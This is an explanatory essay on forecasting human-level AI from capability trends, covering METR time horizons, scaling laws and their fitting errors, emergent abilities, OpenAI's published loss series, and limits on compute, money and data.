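# Forecasting human-level AI from capability trends: scaling assumptions and possible barriers

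## The argument from steady trends to human-level AI

Many forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence use trend extrapolation. A researcher plots some measure of what AI systems can do against their release dates, fits a curve and extends it to predict when systems will reach a level that stands for human ability. Forecasters use this method alongside surveys of experts, prediction markets and models of the supply of computing power.

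Human-level performance here means doing most cognitive work at least as well as a competent professional. Other writers use different definitions, usually under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the choice can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions. Language models drafted most of the review, and the named researchers checked it. It also reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which requires firms to put such machines to work, was 2116.

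Benjamin Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by 80,000 Hours, attributes recent AI progress to four drivers. The first is pretraining, in which a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and other data. The training program alters the numbers after each round to improve later predictions. The second is reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The third is inference compute, the computation the finished model uses on a task. The model can use more of it mostly by producing a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. The fourth is software that gives the model a memory and tools such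 as internet access, turning it into an "agent" that can take many steps towards a goal.

### Two measures of capability

Forecasters most often extrapolate the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals on tasks that ran from one second to 30 hours and had AI agents attempt the same tasks. They then estimated each agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time. The agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

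A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually finish them much faster. It does not mean that an agent can take over any two hours of a professional's day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human baseline to a new hire or a freelancer with little or no background, and nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can apply.

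Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of leading models doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. METR (2026) repeated the exercise with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Todd uses a doubling time of four months for the recent pace.

A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), is broader and harder to picture. The research organisation Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks (standard tests with scored answers) into a single score for each model. Models earn more for doing well on harder benchmarks, and Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that took several of them. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models and changes in the slope are meaningful. To predict a date for human-level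 AI, a forecaster therefore has to relate the ECI to some outside measure, whereas the time horizon, which is given in hours of human work, already looks like a comparison with people. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

### The five premises

Getting from a rising line to a date for human-level AI takes five premises.

1. A measure of capability has risen steadily.
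2. The inputs behind the rise, such as computing power, data, money and researchers, will keep growing.
3. Those inputs will keep buying capability at the same rate.
4. Some value of the measure amounts to human-level performance.
5. Nothing that human-level work needs lies outside what the trend improves.

Premises 2 and 3 together form the scaling assumption. The effect of a false premise depends on which one is false. If money runs short, or each new chip adds less capability than the last, progress slows and human-level AI arrives later than forecast. If the chosen value of the measure was too low, the trend reaches it on schedule but the systems still cannot do the job. A failure of premise 5 is worse for the forecaster, because the trend could then continue indefinitely without producing human-level AI.

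### From twelve hours to a working month

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) puts its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, after correcting a statistical mistake that had inflated the figures for recent models. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. That is 13.9 times the horizon of Opus 4.6, so the horizon must double about 3.8 times to reach it.

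| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time for 3.8 doublings | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | models since 2024 (METR) | 11 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | recent pace (80,000 Hours) | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 207 days | models from 2019 to early 2025 (Kwa and colleagues) | 26 months | April 2028 |

The starting point and the doubling times rest on premise 1, the steady rise in the past, which already involves considerable uncertainty. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. A working month is 5.1 doublings away from 5 hours and 1.3 doublings away from 66 hours. If each doubling takes four months, reaching a working month would take about 20 months from the low end of the interval and about five from the high end.

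Projecting any doublings into the future relies on premises 2 and 3, because someone has to keep supplying the inputs and the inputs have to keep producing doublings as effectively as before. "The same rate" also doesn't specify which past period sets the rate, and that choice alone more than doubles the wait in the table. Even the slowest row gives an earlier date than Kwa and colleagues' central estimate of mid-2029 for a one-month horizon. Their trend had the same 207-day doubling time, but later models were above it.

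Ending the extrapolation at 167 hours, about one working month, relies on premise 4. Kwa and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing this figure. The first is Richard Ngo's argument that an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would also surpass humans at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. The second is that new employees become productive after about a month, so a system with that horizon might be able to learn the background of a job as they do. Neither reason shows that a month-long horizon amounts to human-level performance, and Kwa and colleagues say that their forecast concerns software tasks. The system would also fail at half of its month-long tasks. Ramez Naam raises a related objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which is that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much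 shorter horizons on real work than the benchmark trend implies.

Only premise 5 supports the remaining step, from month-long software tasks to most cognitive work. Horizons differ enormously between kinds of task. METR (2026), by one of the METR paper's main authors, reports that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, which means operating software by looking at the screen. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If the shorter horizon also doubles every four months, computer use trails programming by about two years, which would not seriously undermine the forecast. METR did find similar exponential trends in the other domains it examined. But the calculation assumes that every needed skill has a horizon and that the horizon is growing, and nobody has shown either for some skills.

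### One failure, two readings

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review. Models did less well on tasks that call for judgment. In one, they had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful.

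On one reading, this gap is quantitative, meaning that it shrinks as the current drivers of progress grow and would close at a cost somebody could afford. GPT-4 could only manage programming tasks of a few minutes, and three years of the same kind of progress brought tasks of many hours within reach. Evaluation design might simply require more of that progress.

The other reading is that there is a qualitative barrier. More of what drives progress today would not remove the shortfall, and developers would need a different kind of system or training. One plausible cause is that reinforcement learning needs a score, which more computing power does not by itself provide. For example, no program can readily tell whether an evaluation is worth running, and researchers may find out only months later, if at all.

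A result of zero fits both readings equally well. Repeated results of zero show no trend even if successive models are getting closer, so choosing between the readings requires a different kind of evidence.

### Todd's case for 2030

Todd's article, first published in March 2025 and revised in October 2026, gives the trend argument in full. His threshold is a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, which is stricter than human-level performance as defined above.

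Todd starts with computing power for training, which has grown more than fourfold a year. Better algorithms make each unit go about three times as far each year, so "effective" compute has grown about twelvefold a year. He concedes that the growth of pretraining has slowed, but attributes this to developers finding a better use for their chips in reinforcement learning. More generally, he argues that when one driver of progress slows, researchers look for another, and that they have found one every year or two. If they keep doing so, premise 3 can hold for the field as a whole even though each method runs into diminishing returns. The evidence for this pattern is a handful of cases from a short period, though the field also had far more money and people in each successive case.

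Todd next extends two trends. By September 2026 models could do three-hour tasks at 80% reliability. If progress continues at the pace since 2024, they will be able to do month-long tasks in 2028 and multi-year tasks a year or two later. Revenue from leading AI models has more than tripled each year for over four years and stands at about $100 billion a year. Four more years of that growth would bring it to about $10 trillion, and Todd thinks systems that earned so much would probably be able to do most remote work. Revenue is a cruder measure than task length, but unlike benchmark scores, it reflects what customers will pay for.

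At least one of his own forecasts was too cautious. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models had saturated the benchmark by September 2026. This supports premise 3, at least in mathematics, but does little to support premise 5, because mathematical answers are the easiest to check during reinforcement learning.

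The year 2030 matters because Todd expects the supply of advanced chips, electricity and researchers to fall behind present growth rates at about that time. Either AI will by then generate enough revenue to fund its further development and do a good part of the research, or progress will slow. There are already signs that AI is contributing to the research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. Todd gives 40% to transformative systems within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that arrives before 2036, and 30% to everything else. He adds that these numbers can move by 25 points depending on the day.

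Todd also states the objection he finds strongest. AI may become superhuman at clearly defined tasks but stay poor at ill-defined ones that take a long time and require a lot of background knowledge. Most professional jobs include many of these ill-defined tasks. If programming is half of an engineer's work and becomes ten times faster, the whole job goes slightly less than twice as fast. In this scenario, once AI has taken over the well-defined work, revenue stops growing, and then investment does too. Premises 2 and 5 are therefore not independent, because if the trend misses something that human-level work needs, the money that sustains the trend may also run out. Todd replies that AI is improving quickly at messy work as well, from a lower base. Kwa and colleagues provide some support for this. They found similar rates of progress on the messier and tidier halves of their tasks, although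 a program could score even the messier ones.

### Who accepts the premises and who does not

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also argues from trends. According to 80,000 Hours, the group expects an automated coder around 2027 to 2030, and AI that beats human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years later. This forecast needs only a weaker form of premise 5, because the trend has to cover only the skills that AI research requires, and faster research is then supposed to produce the rest. But AI research includes designing useful evaluations, so METR's result is a particular problem for this argument.

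Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, denies premise 5. In an October 2025 lecture described by R&D World, he argued that language models fail on material unlike their training data, a problem he says he wrote about in 1998, and that sequence prediction is only one of the things a mind does. He favours hybrid designs and specialised systems. He also rejects premise 3, arguing that scaling laws are empirical observations that can stop holding, as Moore's law did, and he cites GPT-5 as a disappointment. This part of his case has not held up well. GPT-5's time horizon was 214 minutes in METR's January 2026 table, compared with 121 minutes for OpenAI's earlier o3, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours half a year after GPT-5.

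In 2022, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so a model trained on text would never learn this, however powerful it became. Todd recounts that within months GPT-3.5 could say what happens to the object with some consistency, and that GPT-4 could do so easily. LeCun's prediction failed, though a correct answer about a table is weak evidence that a system could handle a real one. By 2025 LeCun was saying that AGI might be several years away rather than decades. That view is consistent with denying premise 5 if a different kind of system is expected to reach AGI.

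## Scaling laws, and the step from lower loss to new abilities

Premise 3 is that the inputs to AI development will keep yielding capability gains at the past rate. The most precise evidence for it comes from scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, its training data or the compute used to train it. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The model goes through a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.30. Researchers average these losses over a large body of text.

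The loss is also called log-perplexity. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is the number of equally likely options that would have the same uncertainty as the model's predictions. For example, a loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, the same as for a coin toss.

### The formulas

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They found that loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, which means that each doubling of one of these multiplied the loss by a fixed factor. For parameters, that factor was 0.95, as long as data and compute weren't limiting. For compute, the exponent was 0.050, so a tenfold increase cut the loss by 11%, and halving the loss would have taken about a million times as much compute.

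Extended far enough, these curves approach a loss of zero. That cannot happen, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend would have to flatten at some point. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the flattening into the formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because a sentence can continue in more than one way. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by limited training data. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to over 400 training runs and published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B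 = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). Its size penalty is 0.08 and its data penalty is 0.16, which gives a loss of about 1.94. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would have penalties of 0.04 and 0.09 and a loss of about 1.81. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the larger model would need 100 times as much compute to lower perplexity from 6.9 to 6.1. Another hundredfold increase in compute would lower the loss by only a further 0.06.

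Diminishing returns in loss are thus part of the scaling law, and neither side of the debate disputes them. They would weaken premise 3 only if a small improvement in loss also meant a small improvement in what the model can do.

### How far the formulas can be trusted

Both papers reported smooth curves but gave developers contradictory advice. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to a training setting that Kaplan and colleagues had kept fixed, which made shorter runs look worse than necessary. To test their advice, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an existing model, Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the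 data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests. In the meantime, developers had been building models too large for their data, partly because they relied on a curve that showed no sign of bending.

The published constants were also inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a plot and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 also inflated the data penalty by around 13%. The new fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. It puts Chinchilla's loss at about 1.97 and that of the model ten times larger at about 1.89, so a hundredfold increase in compute lowers loss by 0.09 instead of 0.12. The floor is also higher, which puts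 Chinchilla 0.16 above it, compared with 0.25 under the published constants.

Despite all this, the advice on how to divide compute still holds. It depends mostly on the two exponents being nearly equal, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found it robust. Predicting the loss of a much larger model is harder. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Hoffmann formula on runs larger than those used to fit it and found that it predicted loss poorly, with worse results as the gap in compute grew. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that the form of the curve and the fitting method can change the conclusion. Since the slope can differ between experimental regimes, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal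 theorem.

None of this changes the basic finding that loss has fallen predictably over many orders of magnitude of compute. But the errors are a few hundredths of a unit, and differences that small can matter a good deal. The published formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, slightly more than 0.05 above Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored over seven points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

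### Why loss does not determine abilities

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens depend on grammar, stock phrases and other things that models learn early. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a particular skill, and acquiring the skill raises the model's probability for those tokens from 1% to 90%. The model has gone from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.00045, too little to notice on a scaling plot.

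A smooth loss curve may consist of many sudden gains in ability. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) discusses a proposed explanation in which predicting text requires many separate skills, a few of which matter constantly while most matter rarely. If the importance of the skills follows a power law, so does the loss. A model could pick up each skill all at once and the loss would still decline smoothly, because most skills affect it only slightly. This explanation comes from simplified models, and it is unclear how well they represent training on real language. If it is roughly right, a scaling law predicts how much skill a model will gain in total, but not which skills it will gain next.

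Lower loss does not guarantee more correct answers, either. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports this objection from researchers at Google DeepMind. Loss depends on how confident a model is as well as on how often it is right. Suppose a model always gives the correct token a probability of 45% and some wrong token 55%. It never ranks the correct token first, and its loss is 0.80. A second model gives the correct token 90% nine times out of ten, but on the tenth it is so confident in a wrong answer that the correct one gets 0.01%. The second model has a higher loss, 1.02, even though it is right far more often. Real models do not differ in such an extreme way.

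### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to what they called emergent abilities. According to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), this is when models below a certain size score near chance on some tasks or show no trend at all, so their results don't show how larger models will perform. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump in scores at larger sizes often comes from how researchers score the task, and that a different metric can make it disappear.

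A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of which must be correct, and errors on different steps are independent. Suppose also that each generation of models makes half as many errors per step as the one before.

| Generation | Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 95% | 8% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 28% |
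| 5 | 98.75% | 53% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 73% |

On a test of 100 such tasks, the first two generations would most likely score zero. A forecaster who saw only those scores would have no trend to extend, but could have predicted the rise quite accurately by measuring the individual steps. To this extent, Schaeffer and colleagues are right.

The jump is still real for whoever needs the work done. A half-finished proof or a program that almost runs may be useless, so whole-task success is often the quantity that matters. The finer metric can also hide a step that the model always fails. Suppose a model performs 49 of the 50 steps at 99.9% and always fails the other one. Its average success per step is 97.9%, about the same as generation 4 in the table, but it never completes the task. Measuring steps is informative only if the researcher knows which steps the task requires and checks each one separately.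 For a job such as running a research project, nobody has a complete list of the steps.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews the later work, concludes that carefully chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it. Some improvements have remained sudden under every metric that researchers have tried on them.

### Predicting test scores from loss

Emergence would matter less to forecasters if it were rare. To check how common it is, Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, testing whether a simple formula connected a model's loss on text to its score on each task. In the favourable case, the score follows a straight line when plotted against a fixed mathematical transformation of the loss, so a developer can use results from cheap small models to predict how an expensive large one will score.

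That happened for 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. On some of the other 28, models got worse as their loss improved, and on others they got better and then worse, or the reverse. Some tasks showed only noise or no trend, and some showed the sudden breakthrough that Wei and colleagues had described. These were well-known tests that researchers use regularly, not ones chosen to make the method fail.

The trends also depended on seemingly harmless choices. Comparing models trained on different collections of text requires measuring their loss on a common sample, and it is unclear which sample to use. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one web collection appeared to improve faster than models trained on another when loss was measured on web text. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on programming languages instead, the order reversed. They also compared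 ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and three showed different trends in the two sets of experiments. One of these was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. One group's data seemed to show no trend on BoolQ, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal the trend visible in the other group's data.

The BoolQ case should make both sides careful. An ability may seem not to improve because nobody has yet tested models far enough apart in scale. The 39% figure is also limited evidence about frontier systems. One of the two groups used models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards, and small models score near chance on many tests. Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques may overcome some of the difficulties.

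Other results are more favorable for prediction. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports work by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) in which models with the same loss had about the same capabilities, even when they differed in size, architecture and how they split text into tokens, as long as their pretraining data stayed the same. Developers rarely keep the data the same from one generation to the next, which seriously limits how far this result applies in practice. Even if loss and capability matched perfectly, researchers could only predict what a model can do at losses that some earlier model had reached, not at lower ones.

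These findings are compatible with the steady trends in the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, because both measures pool results from many tasks. If some abilities jump early and others late, the pooled measure can rise smoothly even though hardly any single ability does. Premise 3 can therefore be true of the pooled measure even if nobody can tell when a particular ability will arrive. This is a problem for forecasting human-level AI, which requires most of the abilities in a professional's job to be present together, because a high average doesn't guarantee that they are.

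### OpenAI's loss series

Until late 2026 outsiders could only guess at the losses of leading commercial models. In November OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the company's figures since GPT-3.5 and proposes that developers agree on limits tied to this measure. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured how well each model predicted a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, which it had kept out of training. The figures can't be compared with Chinchilla's because the text is of a different kind.

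| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | below 2.2 | transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.1 | groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 2.0 | further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

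Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these losses. Even with years of access to the loss curve and their knowledge of their own models, researchers at OpenAI could not predict the abilities from the curve. Pachocki expects something important in the next range, at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what it will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for it.

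He acknowledges four weaknesses in the metric. Different developers use different training and evaluation data, which makes their scores hard to compare. The metric does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It leaves out progress made after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning, which greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its loss. And nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on OpenAI's code.

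The compute needed for a further drop in loss depends heavily on the unknown floor. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 means removing 15% of the remaining excess loss if the floor is 0.3, and 44% if it is 0.6. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundredfold increase in compute halves the excess, as it does for Chinchilla under the published constants. The same step would then take about three times the compute with the lower floor and about 46 times with the higher one. Better algorithms would reduce both figures. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. If so, progress may not slow when the loss curve does, but it also becomes hard to say what loss curve would be evidence of a slowdown.

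### Doubts about the graph

According to thezvi, who collected reactions to the essay, GPT-5.2 scored little better in this series than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Scores then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part of it to automated research.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi thinks this unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of held-out data. The shape may also have been affected by OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Taylor and McCoy point out in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that different tokenizers cause systematic differences in perplexity. Loss is an average per token, so if tokens become 5% longer,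 a model as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. Without a correction, the change could hide real improvement in part of the flat stretch. It could not explain the later fall if the models before and after it used the same tokenizer.

The choice of text is harder to rule out as an explanation. Lourie and colleagues found that changing the sample used to measure loss can reverse a comparison between models. A model trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, could improve more on this test than it did in general. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with its oldest models, whose ability to predict code is a poor proxy for their general ability. A second test set of ordinary prose would help show whether the choice of text affected the result.

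The flat stretch plausibly has a real cause. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The article attributes this to a shortage of chips and to the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, most importantly reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5, yet METR's time horizon rose from minutes to hours. This supports Todd's argument about changing drivers, and it also shows that loss is a poor guide to capability when most gains come from sources other than pretraining.

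For the same reason, the series cannot prove that lower loss caused the new abilities in mathematics. thezvi points out that everything about the models was improving at the same time. Better reinforcement learning could have contributed much of the jump, or it could have made use of something that only a better pretrained model had. Telling these apart would require giving models with different losses the same later training and comparing the results, an experiment that OpenAI's essay does not report.

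Comparison with other companies has barely begun. Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with OpenAI's tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that companies with different tokenizers could report loss per byte of text, since a byte is the same length for everyone. Researchers can't yet check whether the same abilities appear at the same loss in different companies' models, because they have only a handful of points from one company, and each threshold was identified after the fact. They could check this if several companies published their losses and the abilities they found at each level.

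### Unforeseen abilities and missing ones

Forecasters who trust the trends can take encouragement from this record. Larger models learned to write coherent paragraphs, pick up a task from a few examples, reason in steps and eventually produce new mathematics, and developers did not need to know how any of these abilities would arise before scaling up. On this view, claims about what current models cannot do, such as LeCun's about the object on the table, have little predictive value. Abilities may also arrive earlier than a cautious forecast allows, particularly if several steps of a task have been improving unnoticed.

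But OpenAI's essay matches losses only to abilities that did appear. It does not mention any that researchers expected at a loss of 0.9 or 0.8 and did not get. Without those failures, nobody can calculate how often an expected ability appears, so the pattern is only weak evidence that any specific one will. It is much safer to predict that something important will appear at a loss of 0.69 than to predict that the ability to judge which experiments are worth running will appear there.

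A sceptic can accept every scaling law and still reject the forecast, because the laws concern token prediction and no law connects that to the particular abilities that human-level work requires. If pretraining teaches the skills that help to predict existing text, then a skill that is rare in the text should appear late and take a lot of compute to learn, but more scale could close that gap. A skill that never helps with prediction might not appear at all. The barrier would then remain even if the loss fell to its floor, unless reinforcement learning or some other method taught the skill.

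Sceptics can't predict abilities from loss any better. If nobody could foresee that models would produce new mathematics at a loss of 0.76, nobody can infer from the same curve that they will still lack good judgment at 0.69. To show that an ability is out of reach, a sceptic needs a reason specific to that ability, such as a lack of suitable training data or of any way to score attempts at it.

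## Whether compute, money and data will keep growing

A chart of capability against release date doesn't show compute, money or researchers. All three grew while the line rose, so anyone who extends the line assumes they will keep growing at the same pace. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute makes the time horizon eight times longer, and compute grows tenfold every 18 months. The horizon then doubles every six months. If compute later takes three years to grow tenfold, the horizon will double only once a year, even though each tenfold increase still makes it eight times longer. In that case, premise 2 has failed but premise 3 still holds.

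### Growth rates and their limits

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. How long this can last depends partly on hardware. In autumn 2025, Transformer reported calculations by Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI. Until GPT-5, each new GPT model had used about 100 times as much training compute as the last. Repeating that jump every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which Josh You considers unrealistic. Repeating it every three years might be feasible, but capacity would still have to grow almost fivefold a year.

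Leaked data suggest that GPT-4's training used about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. A run 100 times larger, on chips three times as good, would need about 800,000 chips for the same length of time. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, by You's estimate. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 800,000 chips need 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. With the same chips, the next hundredfold increase would take a hundred reactors. Better chips would reduce the power needed, but power stations and chip factories take years to build. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI expect compute growth to slow because these lead times are getting longer.

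Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times what GPT-4 used, would be feasible by 2030. If training compute grew 4.5-fold every year from GPT-4's release, it would reach that size in 2029.

Human-written text may run short sooner. Under the Chinchilla rule, data should grow with the square root of compute, so a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would need about 800 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's central estimate of the usable public stock is around 300 trillion. Developers can repeat text, add images and video, or have models write new material, and reinforcement learning depends less on existing human text. This limit is therefore easier to get around than the one on electricity, although nobody outside the companies knows how good the substitutes are.

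Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and eightfold at an annualised rate in 2026. These figures are weaker evidence of acceleration than they seem, because OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth does. Todd considers it crucial whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it accounts for most of the revenue.

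Even the slower rate cannot last long. Todd's case for 2030 ends with revenue of $10 trillion a year, and two years later revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the output of the whole world economy. Compute can outgrow revenue for a while if investors lend against future earnings or if each dollar buys more computation, but neither can sustain more than threefold growth every year for long. Present growth therefore has to end soon after 2030 unless AI greatly enlarges the economy.

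### The pause in pretraining

The first interruption to growth in pretraining compute came well before 2030. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing for its size. In You's view, OpenAI considered it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 followed that summer with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, although the old pattern would have required about 10^27 operations.

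Transformer attributes this partly to a severe chip shortage. A run of that size would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when customers were already using a large share of them and researchers needed others for experiments. Reinforcement learning on reasoning offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. xAI put more into pretraining Grok 4 than anyone had before, but testers did not find the model markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspected that it lacked the algorithmic improvements that other companies had invested in.

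Sceptics took the pause in scaling up pretraining as proof that scaling had stopped working. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that pretraining would scale up again once reasoning lost its cost advantage. Researchers at Epoch AI expected the pretraining trend to resume with GPT-6, and thought spending on post-training could not keep growing at its 2025 rate for much more than a year.

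Events in 2026 favoured McGrew's view, since the steep fall in OpenAI's loss series from GPT-5.3 onwards suggests that the company had not run out of gains from pretraining in 2025. The episode is less reassuring about the supply of compute, because OpenAI had half a million chips and still could not scale up pretraining on schedule.

### Ord's argument about reinforcement learning

Toby Ord has argued that the gains that filled the gap were expensive and partly unrepeatable. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he compared the slopes of two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. The same improvement took a 100-fold increase in inference compute or about a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Longer reasoning at inference also adds to the cost of every task, whereas a developer pays for pretraining once.

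Part of this growth can't be repeated, because reinforcement learning started as a small share of training compute. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning roughly doubles the total, from 101 units to 200. Another hundredfold increase raises the total to 10,100 units, about 50 times as much. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training, and that the next millionfold increase would multiply the cost by a million.

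*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, forecasts a slowdown from the same mechanism. Horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, and it expected them to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizable share of compute spending. On this view, the fast rows of the table in the first section assume that a period of unusually cheap gains will continue.

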